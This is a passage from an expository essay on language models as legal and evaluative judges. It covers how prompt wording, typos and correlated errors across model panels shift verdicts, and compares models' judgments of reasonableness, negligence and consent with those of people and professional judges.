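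Many of the reversals probably came from misreading "not". The models tended to answer whether John was covered even when the question was whether he was *not* covered, so a "yes" that he was covered counted as a verdict that he wasn't. Their reading of "accessory" may not have changed. The cause makes no difference to the customer, but a prompt writer could avoid many of these errors by asking plain questions.

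Rewording the question could have a very large effect. Changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 64 percentage points in the basic version of Llama 70B and by 46 in the version trained to follow instructions.

Consistent answers across wordings can also be worthless. With the four worst formats removed, Llama 1B gave the same answer under every remaining format in 109 of the 138 disputes, more than GPT-4 did. It answered "covered" to the plain question in all 138, and its answers had almost no relation to people's. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to the plain question at least 92% of the time.

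About 30 people had judged each dispute in the original survey. GPT-4, when asked the plain question, matched their answers most closely. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered" (an R² of 0.60). With the best cut-off, these probabilities predicted the human majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always saying "covered". The researchers chose the cut-off using the same human answers, which makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. However, the models' questions mentioned "ordinary speakers of English", while the survey's question did not, and the survey also allowed people to answer "can't decide". These differences in wording may explain some of the mismatch.

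Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel had argued that models could interpret contracts cheaply and consistently, and had tested 20 paraphrases of each of five disputes. Choi tested 2,000 of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers were unreliable, in ways that depended on the model, its training and how the researcher extracted a verdict from its output.

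A model wrote Choi's paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning. This is hard to check under a vague standard. Two lawyers could disagree about whether "Is this landscaping?" and "would most people call this landscaping?" are the same question. The nine insurance formats avoid most of this difficulty, because John cannot be both covered and not covered.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can also name a different winner when it is asked the identical question again. A researcher testing a rewording therefore needs to run each version several times, because a single run of each can't show whether the new words caused a change in the verdict.

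### Newer models

None of the 15 models in the insurance test was a reasoning model, and the version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that modern models are steadier than such results suggest. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and attributed much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring. A scoring program that accepts only one wording marks a correct paraphrase as wrong, so a prompt that changes an answer's phrasing can change its score even if the answer is still correct. When a model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts.

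This objection applies only partly to the insurance test, which relied on the probability of the first word but also checked the full text for the intended verdict. A benchmark score can also stay steady while individual verdicts change.

The swings have probably shrunk for questions with clear answers, but there is less reason to think they have for contested ones. Reordering the arguments still changed many verdicts in the 2026 experiment with AI advocates, though reordering changes the prompt more than rewording does. Repeating the insurance test with current reasoning models would measure sensitivity to wording directly.

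### Misspelled files

The wording of the case can matter too. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied model judges that look for stereotypes in text. They use "noise" to mean typos and informal spelling, and "bias" to mean social prejudice.

In one of their scenarios, two employees work a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The question is who lacked the stamina. A written response may point to one of the two people or say that there is not enough information, and the judge has to decide which person, if either, the response supports. The researchers took 3,822 such responses, added errors and compared each judge's verdicts before and after. Here are the results with typos in about 30% of the words, which they consider closest to real messages:

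| Judge | Verdicts changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The remaining changes were from one person to the other. The typos shifted Llama's answers almost entirely in one direction, so in terms of the error equation they added bias. They shifted GPT-5.4's answers about equally in both directions, which is closer to noise. Some of GPT-5.4's changes may not have come from the typos, because the researchers ruled out random variation between runs only for the three models they ran themselves.

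Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand a whole passage to conclude that it supports neither person, but can pick one of them from a single legible fragment. They acknowledge that the judge may instead have simply matched a garbled name to whichever option looked most like it. They did not ask people to confirm that the garbled passages kept their meaning.

The study used no legal files, and a model had written the responses, so applying its results to litigants requires inference. People without lawyers probably make more spelling mistakes than law firms do. If a model is sensitive to such mistakes, the verdicts in their cases would change more often for reasons unrelated to the merits.

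It is less clear whom this would hurt. The nearest legal equivalent of "neither" is a finding that the evidence does not establish either side's story, and then the claimant normally loses. If typos made a model pick a side in such cases, some of these claimants would win, so bad spelling could help claimants as a group. But it could also make the writer seem less credible. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models judged speakers of African American English more negatively than speakers of standard English, even when the content was the same. Ryu and colleagues added particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English to some passages. The particles changed about as many verdicts as internet slang did, but the researchers did not change the grammar, so their test is weak evidence about real dialects.

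An agency could correct the spelling before the model reads the file, but this is also risky. If a witness writes "I could now see the car", a spelling program cannot determine whether the witness meant "not".

### Fixing the prompt

Defenders of model judges can reply that framing affects people too. Newsom admitted that photographs swayed him. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Holger Spamann and colleagues in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did. Survey respondents also have trouble with negatives. In a 1940 poll reported by Donald Rugg, 62% of Americans would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% would forbid them.

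Models are steadier than judges in some respects. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment in which sympathy for a party had influenced professional judges. It did not influence GPT-4o, which followed precedent instead, and no prompt they tried made the model behave more like the judges. But *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that repeated ratings from one model agreed with each other less than ratings from different human experts did. The insurance study doesn't show whether models are steadier than people, because its human respondents saw only one wording of each question.

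An agency can fix the wording of a prompt and publish it, which it cannot do with a judge's state of mind. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until it produces the desired answer. Newsom thought this no worse than shopping among dictionaries, provided that judges disclose their queries. Disclosure helps only if it includes the discarded attempts. If the agency fixes the prompt before it has seen any cases, users cannot reword it to get the answer they want.

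But somebody still has to choose the wording, and fixing the prompt applies that person's framing to everyone. Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, conclude that human framing choices remain important because models are sensitive to prompts and counterarguments.

Suppose an insurer's staff use the instruction-trained Llama 70B on 1,000 claims like those in the test. Half the time they ask whether the model agrees that the customer is covered, and half the time whether it agrees that the customer is not covered. The same claim can then succeed or fail depending on which question is asked. If the insurer makes everyone use the negative question, this variation disappears, but the insurer approves about 230 fewer claims than before, and about 460 fewer than if everyone used the positive question. In the test, the model nearly always found against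 the customer when asked the negative question, whereas most survey respondents favoured coverage in 84 of the 138 disputes. Measured against the survey, the insurer would have replaced noise with a strong bias in its own favour.

The insurer could instead publish several wordings and use the majority answer. For GPT-4 this would usually give a clear result, since the nine formats split 5–4 or 6–3 in only 13 of the 138 disputes. But the majority answer would still be wrong when most of the wordings shared an error, and the insurer would still choose the wordings.

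Answers can also change when the prompt is fixed. Google's chatbot went from "it depends" to "generally not" on the same trampoline question after the company replaced the model. An agency would have to fix the model version as well as the prompt. Even then, the parties would write their own accounts, so two people with the same facts could still get different verdicts.

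## Agreement among models and the errors they share

A tribunal that doesn't trust one model's verdict can ask several, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. If models from three companies all find a driver negligent, they may all have read the evidence correctly or all made the same mistake, and the verdicts would be the same either way.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a factory prints the scale on its thermometers 3 degrees too high. Each thermometer is reliable, because it gives the same reading every time someone dips it in the same water, but it isn't valid, because that reading is not the temperature. Someone could find the fault by checking one thermometer in melting ice, but not by buying four more from the same factory, since all five would give the same reading.

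For a vague standard there is no melting ice, so researchers usually compare model judges with people.

### Three models and three law students

The European Court of Human Rights decides in four steps whether a state has violated freedom of expression. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law allowed this, whether the interference served a legitimate aim such as public safety, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The last step, proportionality, is the vaguest.

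In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse recent cases under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges compared its analyses of 22 cases with the Court's reasoning and scored them from 1 to 5 for the thoroughness of each step and for overall conciseness. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the students and among the models, and each model's correlation with the students' average.

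| | Thoroughness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Models with each other (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 with students (correlation) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with students (correlation) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with students (correlation) | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The models agreed with each other on thoroughness far more than the students did, but they agreed only weakly with the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. On conciseness, though, the models agreed with each other no more than the students did.

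The students also agreed more than an alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their thoroughness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, and chance alone would have produced much of this agreement because nearly all the scores were high.

Low agreement among the students also limits how well any judge could match them. If two students' scores correlate at 0.09, the reliability of the average of three is 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. A judge that scored every analysis perfectly would correlate with that average at about √0.23, or 0.48. This calculation is rough because alpha is not quite a correlation. Compared with 0.48, GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable, but Claude's 0.16 is still low.

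The proportionality step is better evidence of a shared error. The students found GPT-5.4's analysis weakest at this step, and Raina and colleagues report that the model judges overrated it. General leniency doesn't explain the overrating, since the models' average thoroughness scores were slightly lower than the students' under all three prompts.

In one case, a Turkish prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. He said they were about physiotherapy and a course he was taking. The Court found that withholding them was proportionate, because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point, and its analyses under two of the prompts scored only 2 for proportionality. The model judges had the Court's reasoning in their prompts, so missing information can't explain why they generally scored proportionality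 generously.

The models and the students agreed on which prompt produced the best analyses. A researcher comparing prompts needs to know that, but an applicant to the Court would care about the score in a single case.

Even the students' scores don't measure whether the outcome was right. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the Court's decision in 77% to 82% of cases, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%. The analyses that led to correct predictions averaged 4.27 for thoroughness, compared with 4.20 for those that led to wrong ones.

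### Two small models and nine raters

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had human raters who agreed much better. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and any two of them correlated at 0.967 on average. Two small open models scored each answer three times using a detailed rubric:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
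| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was the steadier judge and the less accurate one. Both models were too generous, and most of Llama's error was bias.

The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either model's scores correlated with the people's. If the quality people saw were the only thing the models' scores had in common, the correlation would be about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. Most of their agreement therefore came from something else. Length is unlikely to explain it, because Llama tended to give longer answers slightly higher scores and Qwen slightly lower ones.

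These models date from 2024, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Current models would probably match people better on such answers. The calculation still shows that two judges' scores can support each other even when neither is close to the human reference answer.

### Irrelevant and relevant changes

Repeating a prompt, swapping the options and rewording the question all test whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A judge whose verdict never changed would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether verdicts change when they should.

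Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Moving "in this basin" to the front of the sentence changes nothing important, so the verdict should stay the same. Replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins" makes the claim much broader, so the verdict should change. The researchers calculated two shares:

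- invariance = the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same
- sensitivity = the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Three people decided which edits were relevant, without knowing which sentence was the original. Using another model for this could have hidden mistakes it shared with the judges.

On average, the seven model judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits (invariance) but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones (sensitivity). Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, at 9.3%, but a test using only irrelevant edits would have ranked it joint first, with an invariance of 97.9%.

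The exact figures depend on the cut-offs the researchers applied to the judges' graded scores. They set each judge's cut-off so that its invariance was at least 0.90. Other cut-offs would have raised sensitivity but also led to more changes after irrelevant edits. The judges were all cheaper models, and even the most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the relevant changes.

The judges were worst at responding to changes in how firmly a claim was stated. They changed their verdicts after 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but after only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Hedges matter in legal files too, where "the driver may have seen the child" and "the driver saw the child" can lead to different findings of negligence. Chen and colleagues did not test legal facts, but their method would work on them if people could agree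 on which edits should matter.

### What averaging can remove

A tribunal might hope that several models would correct each other. Suppose it averages the scores of *n* judges. Each judge's error has a constant part *b*, the bias, which is the same for all of them, and a part that varies from case to case with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the varying parts of any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

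variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so 68% of one judge's variance remains. Here are the shares for other panels:

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 64% | 60% |

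Averaging five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would (1/0.68). Adding more judges with the same correlation can't reduce the variance below 60% of a single judge's.

Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias, because the average of five errors that each contain *b* also contains *b*. Suppose every judge's sentences are 2 years too long on average and σ² is 4. One judge then has a mean squared error of 2² + 4, or 8. The panel of five has 2² + 0.68 × 4, or 6.72. Even an unlimited panel of independent judges would still have 2², or 4.

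The correlated part of the variance also differs from ordinary noise. If the models all misread a certain kind of case, the panel will repeat the error on every such case, and resubmitting a case would not reveal it.

### How strongly models' errors are correlated

The figure of 0.6 is realistic for strong models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers with known preferences. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on a set of safety questions, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On the safety questions, the majority verdict was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. With only 300 questions, that gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a large gain from voting.

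Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The errors of strong models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on RewardBench, and those of three Gemini models at 0.40. Adding five weaker open models to six strong ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models were wrong more often, and the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

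*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models, using a similarity measure that accounts for the models' probabilities.

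One of Kim and colleagues' tests comes closer to judging by a vague standard. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, departures from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

Models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it.

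*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with a different design make different mistakes. It used Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two decision models that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The study took 84 of each model's most confident errors on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had scored, and gave the same items to three language models.

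When Jev was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human score. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The middle verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

The Decider was an exception on one set of essays by English learners, where its errors matched the language models' errors no more than expected. It was also almost as accurate there as the human raters compared with one another. Errors that differ from the language models' are therefore possible, though Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why they appeared only on this set.

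### Do people share errors too?

Judges on human panels aren't independent of one another either. The sentencing commissioners of the 1980s thought that federal judges had shared a tendency to give probation for fraud.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) allows a rough comparison between the errors that models share and those that people share. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The reference answer for each pair was the majority label from a hundred people. Across three sets of items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. By Kohli's estimate, ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. These figures imply error correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 for the models and 0.08 to 0.16 for the people.

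But the comparison favours people because the reference answer is their own majority verdict. If most of them made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The result shows that people's errors were scattered around the majority verdict, but it can't show how much bias they shared.

On the main set, asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

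### When the reference answer is wrong

Models may also agree because they are right and the human label is wrong. Every model that judges such a case correctly then appears to make the same error.

A small number of wrong labels could greatly raise the measured correlation between judges' errors. Suppose three judges each disagree with the labels 8% of the time, as the strong models did on RewardBench. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, their apparent errors would still correlate at about 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues measured. That correlation is therefore consistent with 5% of the labels being wrong, though it doesn't show that they are. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them, and the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used weaker judges, which made so many real errors that a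 few bad labels had little effect on the correlation.

The same explanation would work for the safety questions only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. It also can't easily explain the Colombian results if legal questions there have settled answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch similarly suggest that the models may have applied the written rubrics correctly while the human raters followed unwritten conventions. For example, the top grammar level for the learners' essays mentioned native-like language. A literal reader would seldom award it to a learner, but experienced raters may have been more generous. The human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, whereas Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4% there. Whether the models were too harsh or the raters too generous depends on whether the written rubric or the raters' established practice is the standard.

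Disagreement among the raters makes this harder to settle. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items in Jev's sample of confident errors, and they were unanimous on only 10. But in a separate sample of 12 errors on medical conversations, physicians had been unanimous on 11, and the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, so a shared mistake is the more likely explanation there.

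Agreement between models is still useful evidence that a verdict is right. On Kohli's main set, the nine models' verdict was right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not. The majority was also right more often than the average model (72.0% versus 67.5%). The best single model did about as well as the panel, but nobody could have identified it without reference answers.

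A tribunal could accept the models' unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people. With Kohli's 1,000 items, it would accept 319 verdicts without review, and about 29 of them would be wrong. If the models' errors were independent, it could expect fewer than one wrong verdict.

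## How models apply legal standards compared with people

Most model judges in the last few experiments scored essays or compared chatbot answers. Other researchers have given models and people the same legal questions. The models' answers to many of these questions resemble people's and vary less, but their answers to some cluster around a quite different number. Models also follow written law more strictly than professional judges do.

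### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models to put numbers on legal standards. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, how many loud events a year a football field may hold near a quiet neighbourhood, and how many days the government may detain an immigrant to remove them from the country. Thirteen of the 25 questions came from a survey by the law professor Kevin Tobia, who had found that people's idea of a reasonable amount tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

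About half of the 500 people said what amount was reasonable, and the others said what amount was ideal. The main comparison with the models therefore uses only about 250 people, whom the researchers recruited online. The models came from six companies and dated from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature 1, for a total of 520 answers per question.

No question had a correct answer, so the researchers tested whether the two groups' answers differed in spread, overall shape and direction (whether one group tended to give larger numbers). Spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, shape on 23 and direction on 19. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tests for only two questions, one about construction delays and the other about how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before someone should report them.

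With samples this large, a statistically significant difference can still be small. The test of direction estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer is larger than a randomly chosen person's, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means neither group tends to give larger answers. The result was between 20% and 80% on 21 questions, so the two groups' answers overlapped a good deal. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well.

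Where the spread of answers differed, the models' answers were usually closer together than people's. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, while people's answers varied. Most models said that a city could reasonably charge $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park, and that a technology company could reasonably have no data breaches in a year. Patel and colleagues describe this clustering as treating a standard like a rule.

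The median absolute deviation measures scatter as the median distance of the answers from their group's median. For the length of a traffic stop, it was 3 minutes among people and zero among the models, because most of the models' answers were exactly 15 minutes.

On five questions, the models' answers varied more than people's. The deviation for immigrant detention was 60 days among models and 8 among people, and for the error on a used car's odometer it was 2,000 miles among models and 100 among people. The other three questions concerned lawyers' fees, tracking a suspect's car without a warrant, and how long someone needs to think over a risky business proposition.

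The detention result depends on the measure, as the results on sentencing disparity did. The models' median was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. As a share of the median, the models' deviation was slightly smaller, at 67% compared with 80% for people.

The figures also pool all 26 models, so they mix disagreement between models with each model's variation from run to run. An agency that used a single model would see only the variation between runs. Its decisions could look very consistent even on detention, but how long people were detained might depend heavily on which model it had bought.

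### Where the middle moved

For now, take people's median as the reference answer. One person's typical error is then the scatter among people, and a model answer's typical error is roughly the gap between the two medians, provided that few of the models' answers fall far on the other side. Here are five questions on which the median moved:

| Amount | People's median | Models' median | Typical error, one person | Typical error, one model answer |
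|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 | 6 |
| Immigrant detention | 10 days | 90 days | 8 | 80 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 20 |

For the traffic stop, the models only relocate the error. The scatter disappears, but the typical answer is still 3 minutes off, now always in the same direction. On safety spending, the scatter falls from 5 percentage points to 2, but the typical error doubles. On pollution, the models' answers lean low but are closer to people's median than most people's own answers are.

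This comparison favours people, since the reference answer is their own median. It also uses questions that Patel and colleagues picked because the medians differed. On the question about loud events, the scatter fell from 5 events a year to 2, and the models did not lean significantly either way. If the survey is the right reference, using a model for this question would reduce noise and add little bias.

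The researchers removed extreme answers before comparing the groups, including at least 28 people's answers about detention. Some of those people may have answered 90 days, as many models did. But 219 answers remained, so restoring 28 would not bring people's median close to 90.

### Favouring the powerful or remembering the law

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards the government and corporations. The models allowed longer detention, traffic stops and waits for trial than people did. They also let the police track a suspect's car without a warrant for longer, with a median of 2 compared with 1 for people. The paper gives these figures in days, although the question asked for weeks. The models let employers ban former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6 for people.

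The researchers call this finding preliminary, and they did not design the questions to test it. Their results also include counterexamples. The models set lower limits than people did on city fees for demonstration permits, data breaches at technology companies, and builders' cost overruns.

Some of the models' answers may instead be figures they learned from the law. When someone has a final removal order, federal law gives the government 90 days to carry it out and requires detention during that time. In 2001 the Supreme Court treated six months as a presumptively reasonable limit on detention if removal takes longer. These two figures could explain both the models' median of 90 days and the wide variation in their answers. California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and nearly every model gave that figure.

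Two other answers match legal rules less closely. Federal law normally requires a criminal trial to start within 70 days of the indictment or the first court appearance, whichever is later, while the models' median was 84 days (12 weeks). Massachusetts limits most non-compete agreements to 12 months, which matches the models' median, but other states have different limits or none.

Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that models could have found answers to these questions in their training data. That is plausible for many of the 25 questions, but not for landlord's notice or detention, where the figures appear in statutes and many guides to them. Memory does not explain everything, though, since no law requires car makers to spend 5% of their profits on extra safety features or puts a polluter's chance of reoffending at 30%. On car tracking, a model that was recalling the law should have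 answered zero, because attaching a tracker to a suspect's car is a search and normally requires a warrant.

Tobia's survey suggests a third explanation, that the models gave the usual amount while people gave something closer to the ideal. Patel and colleagues didn't ask anyone for average amounts, so their data can't test this.

A further experiment could set the questions in an invented country and state that its law allows 30 days to carry out a removal order. If the models had been relying on American law learned in training, their answers should fall towards 30 days. If they favour governments, they should still allow more detention than people given the same information.

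Even if memory explains the models' answer of 90 days, whether that answer is biased depends on what it is compared with. It is 80 days too harsh if the standard is the survey, but if the standard is the removal statute, the models are exactly right and the public is 80 days too lenient. A detainee's lawyer could object that the statute only sets how long the government has, and that holding someone for the full period may still be unreasonable when a flight leaves next week.

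Non-compete agreements raise a similar problem because the law varies by state. California enforces almost none of them, so by its standard both the public's answer of 6 months and the models' answer of 12 months are too generous to employers, though both are within the limit in Massachusetts.

### Whose answers the models resemble

Scholars have long suspected that the "reasonable person" standard reflects a particular kind of person. Patel and colleagues therefore compared the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions with those of different demographic groups. The models' answers were closer to those of men than of women, of white people than of others, of people aged 45 or over than of younger people, and of people with a bachelor's degree than of those without.

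These differences were small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference for education was 0.25, which means a simulated set of answers from the graduates would be closer to the models' answers than a set from the other group about 57% of the time. If there were no difference, it would be 50%. For gender, it would be about 53%.

All four differences were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers drew thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same 250 or so people. With enough draws, almost any difference becomes significant. Only about 65 of them were not white, so another sample of people might give a different result.

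The groups also mostly agreed with one another, differing significantly in only three cases across the 25 questions. Men gave higher figures than women for interest rates and permit prices, and graduates gave higher figures for lawyers' fees. All six model families were closer to graduates on lawyers' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates.

### Quick answers without facts

The questions were one line long and gave no facts. A real dispute over a landlord's notice would involve details such as a burst pipe or a tenant who works nights, and a judge would ask what notice was reasonable in that situation. A model that answers "24 hours" to the bare question might still adjust its answer sensibly for a burst pipe, but the study can't show whether it would.

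The researchers also told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning, which may have favoured familiar figures such as 24 hours. People also answered quickly, finishing the survey in under seven minutes on average, or about 16 seconds a question. The study therefore compares first impressions. These are useful for predicting what a chatbot will tell a tenant who asks a casual question, but less useful for predicting how a model would decide a case after reading the file.

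None of the 26 models dates from 2026. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the team plans to test more models and a more diverse group of people, and to track how the models' behaviour changes over time.

### The right direction and the wrong size

Another way to compare models with people is to change one fact and see whether their judgments change in the same way. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used this method to repeat three published experiments on lay judgment, collecting about 10,000 answers from models such as GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answer came from a separate session, so no model could adjust an answer to match an earlier one. Arbel ran two versions of each experiment, one with a persona in the prompt, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leans Democrat, and one without.

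The first experiment, originally by Christopher Jaeger, was about negligence. Someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Legal textbooks emphasise cost. On the usual economic test, skipping a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, and common practice is only evidence of what people ought to do.

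Jaeger's participants cared much more about what most people do. The table gives the change in how negligent the person seemed, on a 21-point scale:

| | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost | Cost effect ÷ custom effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +5.0 | +1.1 | 22% |
| Models with personas | +9.7 | +4.4 | 45% |
| Models without personas | +8.5 | +6.8 | 79% |

Arbel emphasises that the models ranked custom and cost in the same order as people did, contrary to the textbooks. When given personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. But the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to custom and about four times as strongly to cost. The effect of cost on people was too small to distinguish from chance, though Arbel notes that a larger survey might find a real effect. Even the top of the margin of error for people, 2.6 points, is well below the models' 4.4 points.

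The row without personas matters most for a tribunal, which would be unlikely to ask its model to answer as a particular person. Without a persona, the models gave cost almost as much weight as custom, which brought them much closer to the textbooks.

A similar difference in size appeared in Roseanna Sommers's experiment on consent. A customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, calling a camera a bicycle, and in the other the clerk lies about the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet thought the customer had consented more in that version. This is legally odd, because the law generally treats a lie as undermining consent more when it matters more to the victim.

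Seven of the eight models reproduced the pattern for consent. But after the lie about points, people rated consent at 4.7 out of 7 on average, whereas the models with personas averaged 2.4. A court that set the threshold for consent at the midpoint of the scale would therefore find consent based on people's average rating but not on the models'. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there has been deception.

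The last experiment tested whether models' ratings are closer to those of lay people or of lawyers. In the scenario, a company charges a $2.99 fee that appears only in the fine print, after its salesperson and its flyer have both promised no fees. Lay people and legally trained respondents agreed that a court would be quite likely to enforce the fee, that the customer's consent was less clear, and that the fee was unfair. All eight models ranked enforceability, consent and fairness in the same order as the people did. Five models were closer to the lay ratings overall and three to the legal ones, a split that could easily be due to chance.

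Arbel proposes using models as a kind of dictionary of lay judgment, which a judge could consult before declaring what any reasonable person would think. The results support this use fairly well for identifying which facts matter to people. But deciding a case also requires giving each fact the right weight, and the models' weights often differed widely from those of the people they were supposed to represent.

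### War crimes and sympathy

Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o with professional judges, rather than the public, by giving it a war crimes experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had published in 2016. In the original experiment, 31 United States federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which made four versions of the file.

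The judges' decisions depended on sympathy, while precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o and a group of students in the same experiment instead followed precedent, with no clear effect of sympathy. With about eight judges per version, the experiment could detect only a large effect on the judges, so it is better evidence that sympathy influenced them than that precedent did not.

The students' results suggest that people can also show this strictness, which lawyers call formalism. Anyone who knows law mainly from reading it may decide cases this way. In a 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions. Judges write those opinions as if the law alone had led them to the result, even if something else did.

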